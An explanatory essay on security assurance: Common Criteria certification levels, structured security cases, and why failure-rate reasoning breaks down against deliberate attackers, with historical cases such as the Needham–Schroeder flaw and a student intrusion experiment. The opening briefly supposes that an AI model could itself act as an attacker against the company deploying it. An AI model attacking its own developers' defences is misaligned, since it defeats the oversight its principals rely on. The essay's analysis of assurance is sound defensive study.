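# Security assurance against intelligent attackers: security cases, attack-potential ratings and their use for AI systems

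## What a security assurance argument claims, and who has to be convinced

Security assurance is the part of security engineering that gives people grounds to trust a product's defences. Showing other people that the defences will hold is a separate job from building them, and attackers make it harder because they look for whatever the designers overlooked. Engineers have two main tools for this job. A security case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system resists deliberate attack. An attack-potential rating is a score for the effort an attack takes. It comes from the Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating and certifying the security of IT products. Manufacturers of smartcards, firewalls and databases have put products through Common Criteria evaluation for more than 25 years. Companies that release AI models now face a similar problem,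 in which the attackers are people who try to misuse the model and perhaps the model itself.

### The argument and its parts

Most of the vocabulary comes from the first part of the standard, Common Criteria (2022). An asset is anything the owner values, such as the contents of a file. A threat combines an asset, a harmful action on it, and a threat agent able to carry out that action. The standard counts hackers, computer processes and accidents as threat agents. An attacker, in ordinary usage, is a threat agent who acts on purpose. Attackers differ in expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. A vulnerability is a weakness in the product that somebody could use to violate its security requirements in some environment. An exploitable vulnerability is one that an attacker can use where the product actually operates. For example, a flaw that an attacker can reach only over a network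 is not exploitable on a machine without one.

Assurance means grounds for confidence that a product meets its stated security requirements. This is narrower than security. A product that nobody has examined may be secure but has no assurance, and an evaluator may gather strong assurance that a product meets requirements that turn out to be the wrong ones. Evidence is the material that supports the confidence, such as test results, design documents, source code and the report of a team that tried to break in.

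An assurance case puts such material in order. Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases*, a review of 51 papers, take their definition from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing arguments as diagrams. On that definition an assurance case is a reasoned argument, with a body of evidence behind it, that a system will work as intended for a stated use in a stated environment. A security case is an assurance case whose claims are about security. Suppose a company sells a program that encrypts laptop disks. A very small security case for it might run:

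- Claim: a thief who takes a switched-off laptop running version 4.2 of the program cannot read the files on it.
- Argument: the program encrypts the whole disk, derives the only key from the owner's password and leaves no copy of the key behind at shutdown, so the thief has to guess the password.
- Evidence: tests that found no readable data on the disks of switched-off laptops, a review of the code that handles the key, and a calculation of how long guessing would take.

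Real cases have many more layers. Engineers split the top claim into sub-claims, perhaps one for each security property that matters, and keep splitting until a test report or a code review can support each sub-claim directly.

Besides this chain, a security case includes context and assumptions. Context defines the terms of the claim, such as whether a laptop in sleep mode counts as switched off. Assumptions are statements that the argument depends on but does not support, such as that the owner has not taped the password to the lid. Mohamad and colleagues mention a more uncomfortable assumption, that the engineers have identified all the relevant threats. Every security case needs an assumption like this, and testing against the known threats cannot establish it.

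### Who writes, who checks and who relies on the result

The company may find its own case persuasive, but the owner of the laptop loses the files if it is wrong. Common Criteria treats the needs of such "risk owners" as the reason for having evaluations. Owners should be able to defend a decision to expose an asset to a threat, so they need to know whether the defences are sufficient, meaning that they would stop the threats if they worked as described, and correct, meaning that they do work as described. Many owners lack the expertise to judge either point and do not want to take the developer's word for it, so they can ask for an independent evaluation.

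Certification begins with the developer writing a security target, which states what the product must protect, against which threats and under which assumptions. It also specifies the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, version and configuration that the evaluation covers. The evaluated product may be only part of what the customer buys, such as the cryptographic co-processor inside a chip, and the standard forbids presenting the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. Many developers base the security target on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product.

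The security target is in effect an assurance case in a fixed form. The developer lists the threats, sets objectives that would counter them, and translates the product's objectives into detailed requirements. The developer must show that every threat has an objective and every product objective has a requirement, and that each objective and requirement is there for a reason. The developer must also show that meeting the requirements achieves the product's objectives, and that achieving all the objectives counters the threats. For the laptop program, the threat "a thief reads the files" would lead to one objective for the program, to keep the disk unreadable while the machine is off, and one for its surroundings, that users choose long passwords and keep them secret.

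An independent laboratory then evaluates the product. Its evaluators first check whether the security target is coherent, to judge sufficiency, and then whether the product meets it, to judge correctness. They give a verdict of pass or fail and send a technical report to a national body, which handles certification. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) describes how these national schemes base their certificates on the work of accredited laboratories and recognise one another's certificates under an international arrangement. Many of the criteria call for expert judgement, so two laboratories may reach different conclusions, and the national body helps keep their judgements consistent.

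The buyer is the last to be convinced and usually sees the least evidence, mainly the security target and a certification report that summarises the results. The certification system is still large, with 5,394 certified products by November 2023 according to a count by Janovsky and colleagues. Most of these products had cost hundreds of thousands of euros to evaluate, and smartcards made up about a third of the certificates.

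### Requirements and levels

A security target contains two kinds of requirement. Functional requirements describe what the product does. In one of the standard's examples, the product must detect three unsuccessful login attempts. Assurance requirements describe how evaluators will check that it does so, including which design documents the developer must hand over, how much of the code the evaluators see, and how hard they try to break in. Developers write both kinds in a standard language so that buyers can compare products. The two kinds must also be consistent with each other, so a developer who lists very capable attackers among the threats can't ask for only a light search for vulnerabilities.

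Few developers choose assurance requirements one at a time. Part 5 of the Common Criteria standard (2022) groups them into seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, each requiring more evidence than the one below.

| Level | Name | Main additions at this level | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests, a check of the user guidance and a search for publicly known weaknesses | Not stated in the level's description |
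| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Design information and test results from the developer; a vulnerability analysis | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage; controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code or its hardware equivalent; a modular design description | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a restricted notation; a better-structured architecture | Moderate |
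| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies; a layered, simple design | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal proof that descriptions of the design correspond; independent confirmation of all the developer's tests | High |

The words in the last column stand for ranges of attack-potential points. A higher EAL does not always mean a stronger attacker. Moving from EAL2 to EAL3, or from EAL6 to EAL7, adds evidence about resistance to attackers of the same strength.

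The scale also reflects cost. A customer can have an EAL1 evaluation done without the developer's help. EAL4 is probably the highest level a developer can afford to reach with an existing product line, according to the standard. EAL7 suits only products with a very narrow function. The official Common Criteria list, *Certified Products* (2024), has few examples, and two of them are data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction.

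Security evaluation criteria came to separate function from assurance only gradually. The first widely used criteria, the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book, tied a fixed set of security features to a fixed degree of scrutiny in each class. A simple product that needed deep examination therefore did not fit well into any class. At the start of the 1990s, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom issued joint criteria, the ITSEC, which let developers state their own security features and graded the scrutiny separately. The Common Criteria, first published in 1996, merged the American, Canadian and European criteria and became an ISO standard in 1999. The 2022 edition was the first major revision since 2017 and added, among other things, a way to apply different assurance requirements to different parts of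 one product. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2023), a summary by an evaluation company, most new evaluations had to stop using the old version after June 2024, but those that follow a protection profile exactly have until the end of 2026. ISO and IEC have since replaced the first part of the standard again. The foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists only modest changes, mostly to terminology and the rules for claiming conformance, as well as corrections of errors.

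### What the certificate amounts to

A successful evaluation formally concludes that all the assurance requirements have been met, and that there is therefore the specified level of assurance that the product meets its functional requirements. If the buyer's environment also meets the objectives set for it, the buyer has grounds to believe that the product and environment together counter the listed threats. The claim is limited to the evaluated version, used in that environment, against attackers up to a specified strength.

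A certificate applies to an exact build of a product. Common Criteria's list shows Microsoft SQL Server 2022 for Windows, build 16.0.4025.1, with a certificate at EAL4 from September 2023, and build 16.0.4105.2 with one at EAL2 from May 2024, both with the same addition for handling reported flaws. A buyer who knew only that "SQL Server 2022" had a certificate would not know which level applied. Certificates normally stay on the list for five years, a long time in software, and a significant update calls for another evaluation. People also find vulnerabilities in products after certification. The developer may then repair the product or rewrite the security target so that the new vulnerability falls outside it. Either way, the old result may no longer be valid.

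A developer can keep many hard problems out of the evaluation by assigning them to the product's environment. Evaluators accept assumptions about the environment without testing them, although they can object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product. Examples in Common Criteria include assumptions that users will not write down their passwords and that the product will not be connected to an untrusted network. A third-party component also goes into the environment if nobody can supply evaluation evidence for it, and the security target then requires only that it work as intended. The standard also has no criteria for the inherent strength of cryptographic algorithms. It leaves any such assessment to the national scheme, so the laptop program's algorithms would need a separate examination.

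The buyer therefore has to check that the threats in the security target match the real ones, that the real surroundings can meet the stated objectives, and that staff follow the developer's guidance when they install and run the product. If any of these checks fails, the buyer cannot rely on the assurance. For example, a hospital whose nurses share one laptop password would get little from a certificate for the disk-encryption program.

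Strength is the easiest of the three to misread, because developers may add requirements to a level and mark the result with a plus sign. The official list shows both Fortinet's firewall software FortiOS 7.0.7 and a data diode called DataDiodeX at "EAL4+". The firewall's plus stands for better procedures for handling reported flaws, so its evaluation still covers only attackers of enhanced-basic potential. The diode's plus stands for the most demanding of the standard's five levels of vulnerability analysis, which tests resistance to attackers of high potential. A certificate can also count for less abroad, because under the international arrangement other countries need only treat EAL3 or higher as equivalent to EAL2, unless the product follows a protection profile developed jointly by the member countries.

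A product can also pass with weaknesses that the evaluators know about. The standard calls a weakness a residual vulnerability if the attackers anticipated in the product's environment could not exploit it but stronger ones could. Suppose an attacker could defeat the laptop program by renting ten thousand processors to guess passwords, but the developer claims only that the program resists basic attackers, who could not do this. The evaluators can record the weakness and still pass the program.

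## Why arguments about random failure do not work against an attacker

A Common Criteria certificate states how strong an attacker the product should resist, but not the probability of a break-in. Safety engineers, who try to prevent accidents, usually want a probability. They estimate how often a brake or a pump controller will fail and compare the estimate with an acceptable rate. To support the estimate, they run long tests, back up one protection with another and study records of past accidents. These methods suit random failure, which comes from wear, chance or accident, but an attacker chooses when and where to cause a failure.

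*Programming Satan's Computer*, a paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham, distinguishes accidental failures from those caused by an opponent. Most engineers program what the paper calls Murphy's computer, a more or less good machine on which things go wrong by accident. A network under an opponent's control is Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of encrypted messages with which people and machines prove who they are. These protocols often have only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding errors in well-known ones years after publication.

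### Failure rates

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) describes the simplest model of software failure, in which every input has the same chance p of causing a failure, regardless of what happened before it. If testers pick n inputs at random from those the system will receive in use, the chance that it handles all of them correctly is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If p were any higher, n clean tests would have less than a 5% chance of happening, so engineers who see n clean tests say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. Three thousand clean tests support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 uses, and three million support a claim of less than one in a million.

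Suppose a payment terminal receives 1,000 messages a day and wrongly approves one message in a million. Under random use it makes a wrong approval about once every 1,000 days, which a shop might well accept. But a thief who has found one of the messages that the terminal wrongly approves can send it 20 times in an afternoon and get 20 wrong approvals. The failure rate is still one in a million under random use, but it is 100% for the thief.

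Finding the message may not take long either. A thief who buys a terminal of the same model and sends it 100 random messages a second will find a bad one after 10,000 seconds on average, or less than three hours. Someone who can read the terminal's code may not need to search at all.

The 3/n rule holds only if the tests resemble actual use, and tests that resemble honest use leave out the inputs that only an attacker would send. Littlewood and colleagues, most of them reliability researchers at City University in London, picture a fault as the set of inputs that trigger it. How often the system fails then depends on how often its users send those inputs, so a reliability figure always describes a system and its environment together. Engineers could in principle list every possible input to ordinary software, but it is doubtful that they could list every possible attack, since an attacker's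 job is sometimes "to invent that which has not been thought of". Attackers also learn, and they drop a line of attack once it seems exhausted. Littlewood and colleagues therefore conclude that in security there is never the fixed pattern of use that reliability calculations rely on.

In 1978, Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol with a flaw that honest use would never have revealed. The protocol is meant to let two people, Alice and Bob, confirm that they are talking to each other. Each has a public key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob. Bob sends back Alice's number and a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted for him. Only Alice could have read Bob's message, so Bob concludes that he is talking to her.

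Now let Alice start an exchange with Charlie, who is dishonest:

1. Charlie decrypts Alice's opening message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on, posing as Alice.
2. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Charlie cannot read the reply but passes it to Alice.
3. Alice takes it for Charlie's answer, decrypts it and sends Bob's number to Charlie, encrypted for Charlie.
4. Charlie sends the number to Bob, who now believes that Charlie is Alice.

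Gavin Lowe pointed out this flaw in 1995, 17 years after the protocol was published. In the meantime, the protocol would have worked in any number of runs between honest participants. Adding Bob's name to the second message fixes the flaw, because Alice then sees that the reply did not come from Charlie.

Paulson (2022) points out in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that the attack works only if Alice opens an exchange with a dishonest person. Needham and Schroeder had stated their assumptions at the start of their paper, and the intruder they described could copy, alter and replay messages on the network but was not one of its legitimate users. Needham, whom Paulson knew, was "jolly annoyed" by the criticism. Under those assumptions, the attack falls outside what the designers had promised to prevent, even though it leaves Bob talking to Charlie instead of Alice.

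### Redundancy

Safety engineers often get a very low failure rate by combining two protections that each have a moderate one. Suppose a bank has two programs check every transfer, and each wrongly passes one bad transfer in 1,000. If the programs fail independently, both pass the same bad transfer with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Multiplying the rates is attractive because it greatly reduces the testing needed. Supporting the one-in-a-million figure by testing the pair as a single unit would take three million clean tests, while supporting each program's one-in-1,000 figure takes only about 3,000.

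A shared flaw makes the multiplication wrong even without an attacker. Say that both programs use the same code to read account numbers, and that a bug in it causes a tenth of each program's failures. Both programs then fail together on about one in 10,000 bad transfers, a hundred times as often as the multiplication predicts. An attacker who knows about the bug submits only transfers that trigger it, so both checks fail every time.

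Even without a shared flaw, the attacker may be able to beat the checks one at a time. Suppose the two programs look at different parts of the transfer, and the bank's error message shows which of them refused it. A thief who had to beat both checks at once would need a million tries on average. With the error message, the thief can vary the first part until it passes the first check, which takes about 1,000 tries, then keep that part fixed and vary the second for about another 1,000, making about 2,000 in total. A third check of the same quality would raise the total to about 3,000, whereas multiplying the odds would give a billion.

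Defences also fail one after another when defeating one gives the attacker the means to defeat the next. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) had students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden attack a working university computer system of 22 workstations and a central file server. The students had physical access to the workstations but not the server. Nine of them tried restarting a workstation in a maintenance mode that gives full control to whoever is at the keyboard, and all nine succeeded. Seven then used that control to take over the server as well. Multiplying the chance of losing a workstation by the chance of losing the server would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing both.

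Defenders can try to make their protections fail in different places, for example by having separate teams build them with deliberately different methods. Littlewood and colleagues call true independence between programs "unattainable", but they cite theoretical work in which this forced diversity does even better than independence would, because each program tends to be strong where the other is weak. They suspect that attackers could use diversity too, since a group whose members deliberately try different approaches may explore more possible attacks than one whose members all start with the same approach.

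### Accident records

Past accidents are a good guide to future ones if the causes stay much the same and one accident does not cause the next. A cracked axle on one train does not crack axles on others, but an attacker who finds a weakness can teach others to exploit it. Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work overnight, while its main computers were busy with other jobs. It stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that the machine could check the PIN by itself, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine discovered that he could put somebody else's account number on his own card and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to others. At least two criminal trials followed, and the bad publicity forced the bank to have its central computers check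 every withdrawal. The bank's records from before the discovery would have shown no fraud of this kind.

Satellite television companies had the same trouble on a larger scale. In one case, attackers obtained a secret key, possibly by probing the chip on a single smartcard, and could then use it to reactivate other cards the company had disabled. In another, someone with a valid card posted online a log of the messages between the card and the decoder, and viewers used it to decrypt programmes they had recorded. Anderson and Needham put the industry's losses from such attacks at hundreds of millions of pounds.

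Break-ins should therefore come in clusters, as Littlewood and colleagues expected for vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit again after the first success. Later data support this expectation. The usual model of random failure is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a steady average rate. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, described work from 2017 in which researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory found marked departures from that process in some sets of intrusion records. The clusters were clearest in the largest sets. The researchers studied when analysts detected intrusions, so some of the clustering may come from how the analysts work.

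A record with no break-ins is also hard to interpret. Engineers usually assume that a machine in use is always exposed to accidental failure, so ten years without one are some evidence that it is reliable. But a computer system that nobody has tried to attack can go ten years without a break-in however weak it is. Attackers weigh the likely reward against the effort and the risk of getting caught, so the first serious attack may come only after the owner puts something more valuable on the system. They can also wait until nobody is watching.

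### Chance and ignorance

Ordinary failure rates combine two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, in processes whose outcomes vary even for people who understand them well, such as the roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that is already settled, such as whether a program contains a particular bug. Investigation, such as reading the program's code, can often resolve epistemic uncertainty but does not reduce aleatory uncertainty.

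Littlewood and colleagues find two sources of uncertainty about a program's reliability: which inputs will arrive, and which untried inputs will make it fail. In random use, it is reasonable to treat the arrival of inputs as chance, and a long record of past results is then good evidence about future ones. But an attacker chooses the inputs and so knows which one comes next. Because the attacker doesn't fully know the system and the owner doesn't know the attacker's plans, the two can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same break-in. The attacker can also learn more about the system without the owner seeing, by studying manuals or practising on another copy.

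We can still express ignorance as a probability, as Littlewood and colleagues do by treating probability as a person's degree of belief given the evidence. But a belief that a product has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw does not mean that one attack in a hundred will succeed. Attacks that depend on the flaw will all fail if it is absent, but may succeed every time if it is present and the attacker knows how to use it.

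Randomness still protects a system when the defender introduces it, for example by choosing passwords at random. The Chalmers system allowed about 10,000 password guesses a second. At that rate, a password picked at random from the some 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters would have taken about four months to guess on average. But people do not pick passwords at random, and in one run of about 24 hours on all 22 workstations, a guessing program found seven. They included the name of a car model, the name of the user's wife and "siddhart", a shortened name of the Buddha. "Siddhart" has eight letters, but a guessing program can take words like it from a dictionary or an encyclopedia.

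### Replacing time with effort

Reliability engineers estimate how long a system will run before it fails. Littlewood and colleagues hoped to keep the same mathematics for deliberate attacks by replacing time with the effort attackers will spend before they get in. Effort here combines money, working time, skill and experience. It can include a bribe, which takes almost no time, or the work of planting a hidden flaw before the system goes into use.

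Let E be the effort that attackers spend up to the next breach. The security function is R(e) = P(E > e), the probability that the system survives an effort of e. If R(100 hours) is 0.9, attackers who put in 100 hours have a 10% chance of getting in. The hazard rate measures how likely a breach is with the next small amount of effort, given that earlier effort has not caused one. It equals f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E.

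In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant, λ, and R(e) = exp(−λe). This is the exponential distribution, which engineers use for random failures. If the average time to a breach is 50 hours, a system has a 37% chance of surviving 50 hours of attack. An attacker who has already failed for 50 hours can expect to need another 50, because the hazard rate stays the same however long the attack has lasted.

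This seems a poor description of a person trying to break in. Attackers presumably try their most promising ideas first, so the hazard rate should fall as they run out of good ones. They also learn from their failures, which should raise it. An attacker trying 10,000 possible codes without repeating any has a one in 10,000 chance on the first guess, but a one in 1,000 chance after 9,000 failures. By then the list of rejected codes would also help other attackers, even without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues thought that the two tendencies might roughly cancel out and leave an exponential curve, but they had no data to show it. They also doubted that R(e) always falls to zero, since some systems might withstand unlimited effort.

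Adding up the efforts of several attackers is harder still. If the attackers are alike and independent and the hazard rate is constant, only their total effort matters, so 1,000 people who each spend an hour are as dangerous as one person who spends 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues ask whether this is reasonable but leave the question open, along with many others. It probably is not reasonable, since 1,000 beginners may all spend their hour on the same few tricks, while one persistent expert gets much further.

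Even a well-measured R(e) would not be enough to find the chance of a breach in the next five years. The owner would also need to know how much effort attackers will put in during that time, which depends on who they are and what they hope to gain. Littlewood and colleagues set this aside as hard to know, and preferred to treat security as a system's ability to withstand a given amount of effort. Common Criteria levels are conditional in the same way, but they use a points score where Littlewood and colleagues wanted a probability.

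### Students as attackers

The Chalmers experiment was a pilot to find out whether anyone could collect data for such a theory. Olovsson and colleagues recruited final-year computer engineering students who had a strong interest in computers and were already ordinary users of the system. They told the students to record their effort, motives and expected rewards, to do no real damage and not to work together. Everyone who followed the rules would receive a fixed payment. The organisers also offered prizes for points to make the students behave like real attackers. They let the students believe there was a scoring scheme, but had not worked one out.

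Of the 22 students who came to the first briefing in February 1993, 13 took an active part. They submitted 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches over seven weeks, almost half of them in the first few days. About two-thirds of the attack methods were standard ones that the students seem to have already known or that used existing software.

| Standard method | How it works | Who tried it | Result |
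|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance-mode restart | The attacker restarts a workstation in a mode that gives full control to the person at the keyboard | 9 students | All 9 took over a workstation, and 7 went on to the server |
| Password guessing | A program encrypts likely passwords and compares them with the stored, encrypted ones | 6 students | 4 reported success |
| Keystroke capture | A program records what other users type, in the hope of catching a login | 4 reported attempts | One attempt caught 28 passwords, including the system owner's |

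The effort records were less satisfactory. Some students who captured a workstation and then the server reported one attack, while others reported two. Some announced an attack and never said how it ended. The automatic log recorded more than 73,000 commands, but most came from programs running by themselves, and it missed whatever the students did on other computers. Olovsson and colleagues warn that the totals of attacks and breaches mean little on their own.

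Two of the organisers later went further, concluding from experiments of this kind that traditional reliability methods could apply. *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996) suggests that an attacker goes through three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare and mostly due to luck. In the standard attack phase, the attacker uses known methods and succeeds much more often. In the innovative phase, the attacker has run out of known methods and must invent new ones, so the success rate drops again. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution. The journal version, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997), repeats the conclusion about reliability methods.

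This is the best evidence here for keeping probability, but it covers a narrow case. A steady rate of success is plausible when attackers work through a stock of known tricks on a system that is open to many of them. Once the owner closes those holes, most of the standard phase disappears and attackers have to innovate. Successes are then rare and data are scarce. The pilot also banned attackers from working together, which prevented the sharing of tricks that did so much damage in the bank and television cases. Littlewood and colleagues advised starting with systems of modest security, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study. A manufacturer who wants to show that a smartcard resists highly capable attackers would have too few.

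### Software safety has some of the same problems

Most of this is already familiar to safety engineers. Software does not wear out; it fails because of a human mistake in its specification, design or code, and every copy contains the same mistake. The failure looks random only because nobody knows when the conditions that trigger it will occur. Two programs written from the same faulty specification can fail together even without an attacker.

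Testing has limits in safety engineering too. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion uses takes three billion tests without a failure, or about 95 years at one test a second. Littlewood and colleagues, who came to security from that field, admitted that attempts to demonstrate extremely high reliability had been "notably unsuccessful" for software and design faults. Safety engineers who need such figures also have to argue from how the system was designed and built.

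Littlewood and colleagues take the reply further, arguing that an unforeseen input surprises a system's owner equally whether an attacker invented it or an odd combination of circumstances produced it. They suggest that natural events may sometimes surprise us more than other people can, since people share so much of their culture. They think the differences between attacks and accidental failures might require only care over the details, but that experiments would have to settle the matter. Anderson and Needham think that security thinking can also help with reliability, and recommend that designers of fault-tolerant systems sometimes imagine the computer as "thoroughly wicked".

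The reply is right that ignorance limits both kinds of argument. It is less convincing about the other things attackers do, because noticing a design fault by accident does not make it occur more often. If the payment terminal makes one wrong approval in ordinary use, its manufacturer can expect about 1,000 days to pass before the same terminal makes another, which gives it time to find the bug and send out a fix. A thief who discovers the message that causes the error has no reason to report it, and can use it that evening on every terminal of the same model within reach.

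## How a security case is built and challenged

Engineers who cannot rely on failure statistics have to explain why particular attacks would not work. A security case sets out these explanations so that other people can look for mistakes in them. In *Arguing Security*, Goodenough, Lipson and Weinstock (2007) build one around the buffer overflow, the programming error that attackers had by then exploited most. Suppose a hospital's program sets aside 100 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for each patient's name. If the program does not check the length, a 300-byte name overwrites the neighbouring memory. An attacker who knows what lies next to the buffer may be able to choose the extra bytes so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions.

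### A worked example

The top claim is that the system is acceptably secure. It needs context to define "acceptably", such as a document that ranks possible breaches by the losses they would cause. Goodenough and colleagues insist that every claim be a statement that is either true or false, such as "the tool detected no defects", rather than a task, such as "run the analysis tool". They also keep the method out of the top claim, because "acceptably secure through the use of a virtual private network" would mix up what the engineers want to show with how they intend to show it.

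Goodenough and colleagues divide the top claim by the stage at which a weakness could arise:

- Top claim: the system is acceptably secure.
- First level: four subclaims, covering weaknesses in the requirements, the design, the code and the operation of the system.
- Second level, under the code: the program has no buffer overflows, with a similar subclaim for every other common coding error.
- Evidence on overflows: training records, a code review, static analysis (a tool inspects the code without running it) and tests with invalid input.

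None of this evidence is conclusive, and a reviewer should expect the case to deal with at least one objection to each item.

| Evidence | What it supports | Objection | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | The programmers knew how to avoid overflows | People who know a rule still break it | Evidence from the code itself |
| Code review | Experienced programmers looked for overflows and found none | They may have missed some, or skipped some files | A list of the files they read, and a count of how many planted errors they caught |
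| Static analysis | The tool gave no warnings, or every warning was a false alarm | The tool may miss some overflows, and a hurried developer may dismiss a real warning | Trials of the tool on code with known overflows, and a written reason for each dismissed warning |
| Invalid-input tests | The program rejected malformed input or handled it safely | The testers tried only a few of the inputs an attacker could send | A measure of how much of the code the tests exercised |

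Using several methods helps only if they miss different flaws. Suppose the hospital's program uses another company's software library to read scanned documents. The reviewers do not have the library's source code, the analysis tool checks only the hospital's own code, and the testers send malformed names but no malformed scans. All three methods can then miss an overflow in the library.

Goodenough and colleagues would accept review, static analysis or testing alone for a minor type of error. They would use two or all three where an error could do more harm. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, prefer a stricter rule, "as confident as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, developers must supply every useful form of evidence unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk and the confidence it would add. A program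 that handles medical records and accepts input from the internet would probably need review, static analysis and testing.

### Where the attacker gets in

Even if the evidence is right and the hospital's program has no overflows, an attacker can still type a name of ordinary length that contains a database command. If the program passes the name along unchecked, the database may carry out the command. Everything in the overflow branch of the case would still be true, but the case needed another branch for this threat, and a reviewer could not have learned from the existing branches that it was missing.

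A challenger can also question a case's assumptions about the environment. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (Mohamad, 2021) gives an example case for a vehicle's headlamps, which assumes that the headlamp system is physically protected. On some cars it is not. In 2023 Ken Tindell, an engineer who specialises in vehicle networks, described how thieves pulled a headlamp loose, connected a device to its wiring and sent false messages that made the car behave as if the owner's key were present. A case that relies on this assumption could have excellent evidence for every claim and still be of no use to the owner of such a car.

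Attackers can also exploit a gap between two true claims. Suppose one team at the hospital shows that the network module rejects every name longer than 100 characters, and another shows that the storage module never overflows its buffer if the name takes up at most 100 bytes. In the most common text encoding, a Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so a name of 100 Chinese characters can pass the network module's check but need 300 bytes of storage. The case is missing the claim that every name the network module accepts takes up at most 100 bytes. If someone had written that claim down, a tester could have shown within minutes that it was false. Goodenough and colleagues advise writers who are in doubt to include too many steps rather than too few, since a step that seems obvious to the writer may not be to the reader.

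The same problem can arise at the top of the case. The hospital may have good evidence about its requirements, design, code and operation, but the top claim follows only if attackers have no other way in. Bribing a supplier to alter the program before delivery does not fit neatly under any of the four headings.

### Three ways to divide the argument

A common approach is to list the threats and make one claim about each, for example that an outsider cannot alter a patient's record. Reviewers can easily compare such a list with reports of real attacks. But the case will not cover any threat missing from the list, and treating threats one at a time can hide attacks that combine them. For example, a page that reveals which usernames exist and a login form that allows many attempts may each seem harmless, but together they make passwords much easier to guess. Even engineers who identify every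 threat can choose countermeasures that are too weak, as *A Proposal on Security Case Based on Common Criteria* points out.

CASCADE, which Mohamad and colleagues developed with Volvo Trucks, starts from assets instead. Its headlamp case runs roughly as follows:

1. The engineers identify the assets, here the messages on the vehicle's internal network and the firmware of its control units.
2. They set security goals for each asset. One goal is that nobody can tamper with the messages, because a false message might switch off the headlamps during a drive at night.
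3. They list threats to each goal, such as a forged lamp signal.
4. They look for attack paths. For example, an attacker might break into the navigation unit over the mobile network.
5. They decide whether to accept, reduce or transfer each risk, and write requirements for those they want to reduce. One requirement is to check that incoming data comes from a valid sender.
6. They attach evidence, such as verification reports, to the requirements.

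Starting from assets keeps attention on what the owner could lose, but attackers also use things that nobody values much for their own sake. The driver may hardly care about the navigation unit's mobile connection, but an attacker could use it to reach the lamps. CASCADE therefore adds a search for attack paths, so the quality of the case again depends on a list of attacks.

The published example also has a gap. One claim is that an attacker cannot compromise the navigation unit over the mobile network, but the claim directly below it, which should support it, is only that the engineers have reduced the risk. Reducing the risk may be reasonable, but it does not make the attack impossible. The upper claim should have been that the remaining risk is acceptable, with a reason.

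A developer who wants a certificate can organise the case around the Common Criteria. Kaneko, Yamamoto and Tanaka (2013) propose one way to do this in *CC-Case As a Integrated Method of Security Analysis and Assurance*. The case's top claim is that the security specification is secure. The engineers split this into claims about the security concept, the choice of countermeasures and the summary specification, which describes how the product will meet its requirements. At each stage they obtain the customer's approval and store it as evidence, along with a record of any risks they have decided not to treat.

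This gives the developer the material for a security target, and the stored records make later changes easier. However, the method covers only the requirements stage, so a programmer could still introduce an overflow while implementing a good specification. Customer approval is also weak evidence of security. Kaneko and colleagues themselves remark that customers often take little interest in security functions and vaguely want no trouble and no expense. Such a customer may approve a specification without noticing that it omits a threat. Applying the Common Criteria might not reveal the omission either, because the standard does not prescribe a method for finding threats. Kaneko and colleagues designed CC-Case partly to fill this gap.

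### Is the list complete?

CASCADE turns the usual assumption that the engineers have missed nothing relevant into explicit claims that a reviewer can challenge. Wherever the engineers divide the argument, they claim that the division is complete, and wherever they use evidence, they claim that it justifies enough confidence. But in the published headlamp case, the engineers give no evidence for their claim that they have identified all relevant assets.

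Engineers usually support completeness claims with checklists. STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, has six headings: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Most attacks fit under one of them, so the headings are good prompts. But an engineer can complete the checklist by writing one threat under each heading and still miss a more important spoofing attack.

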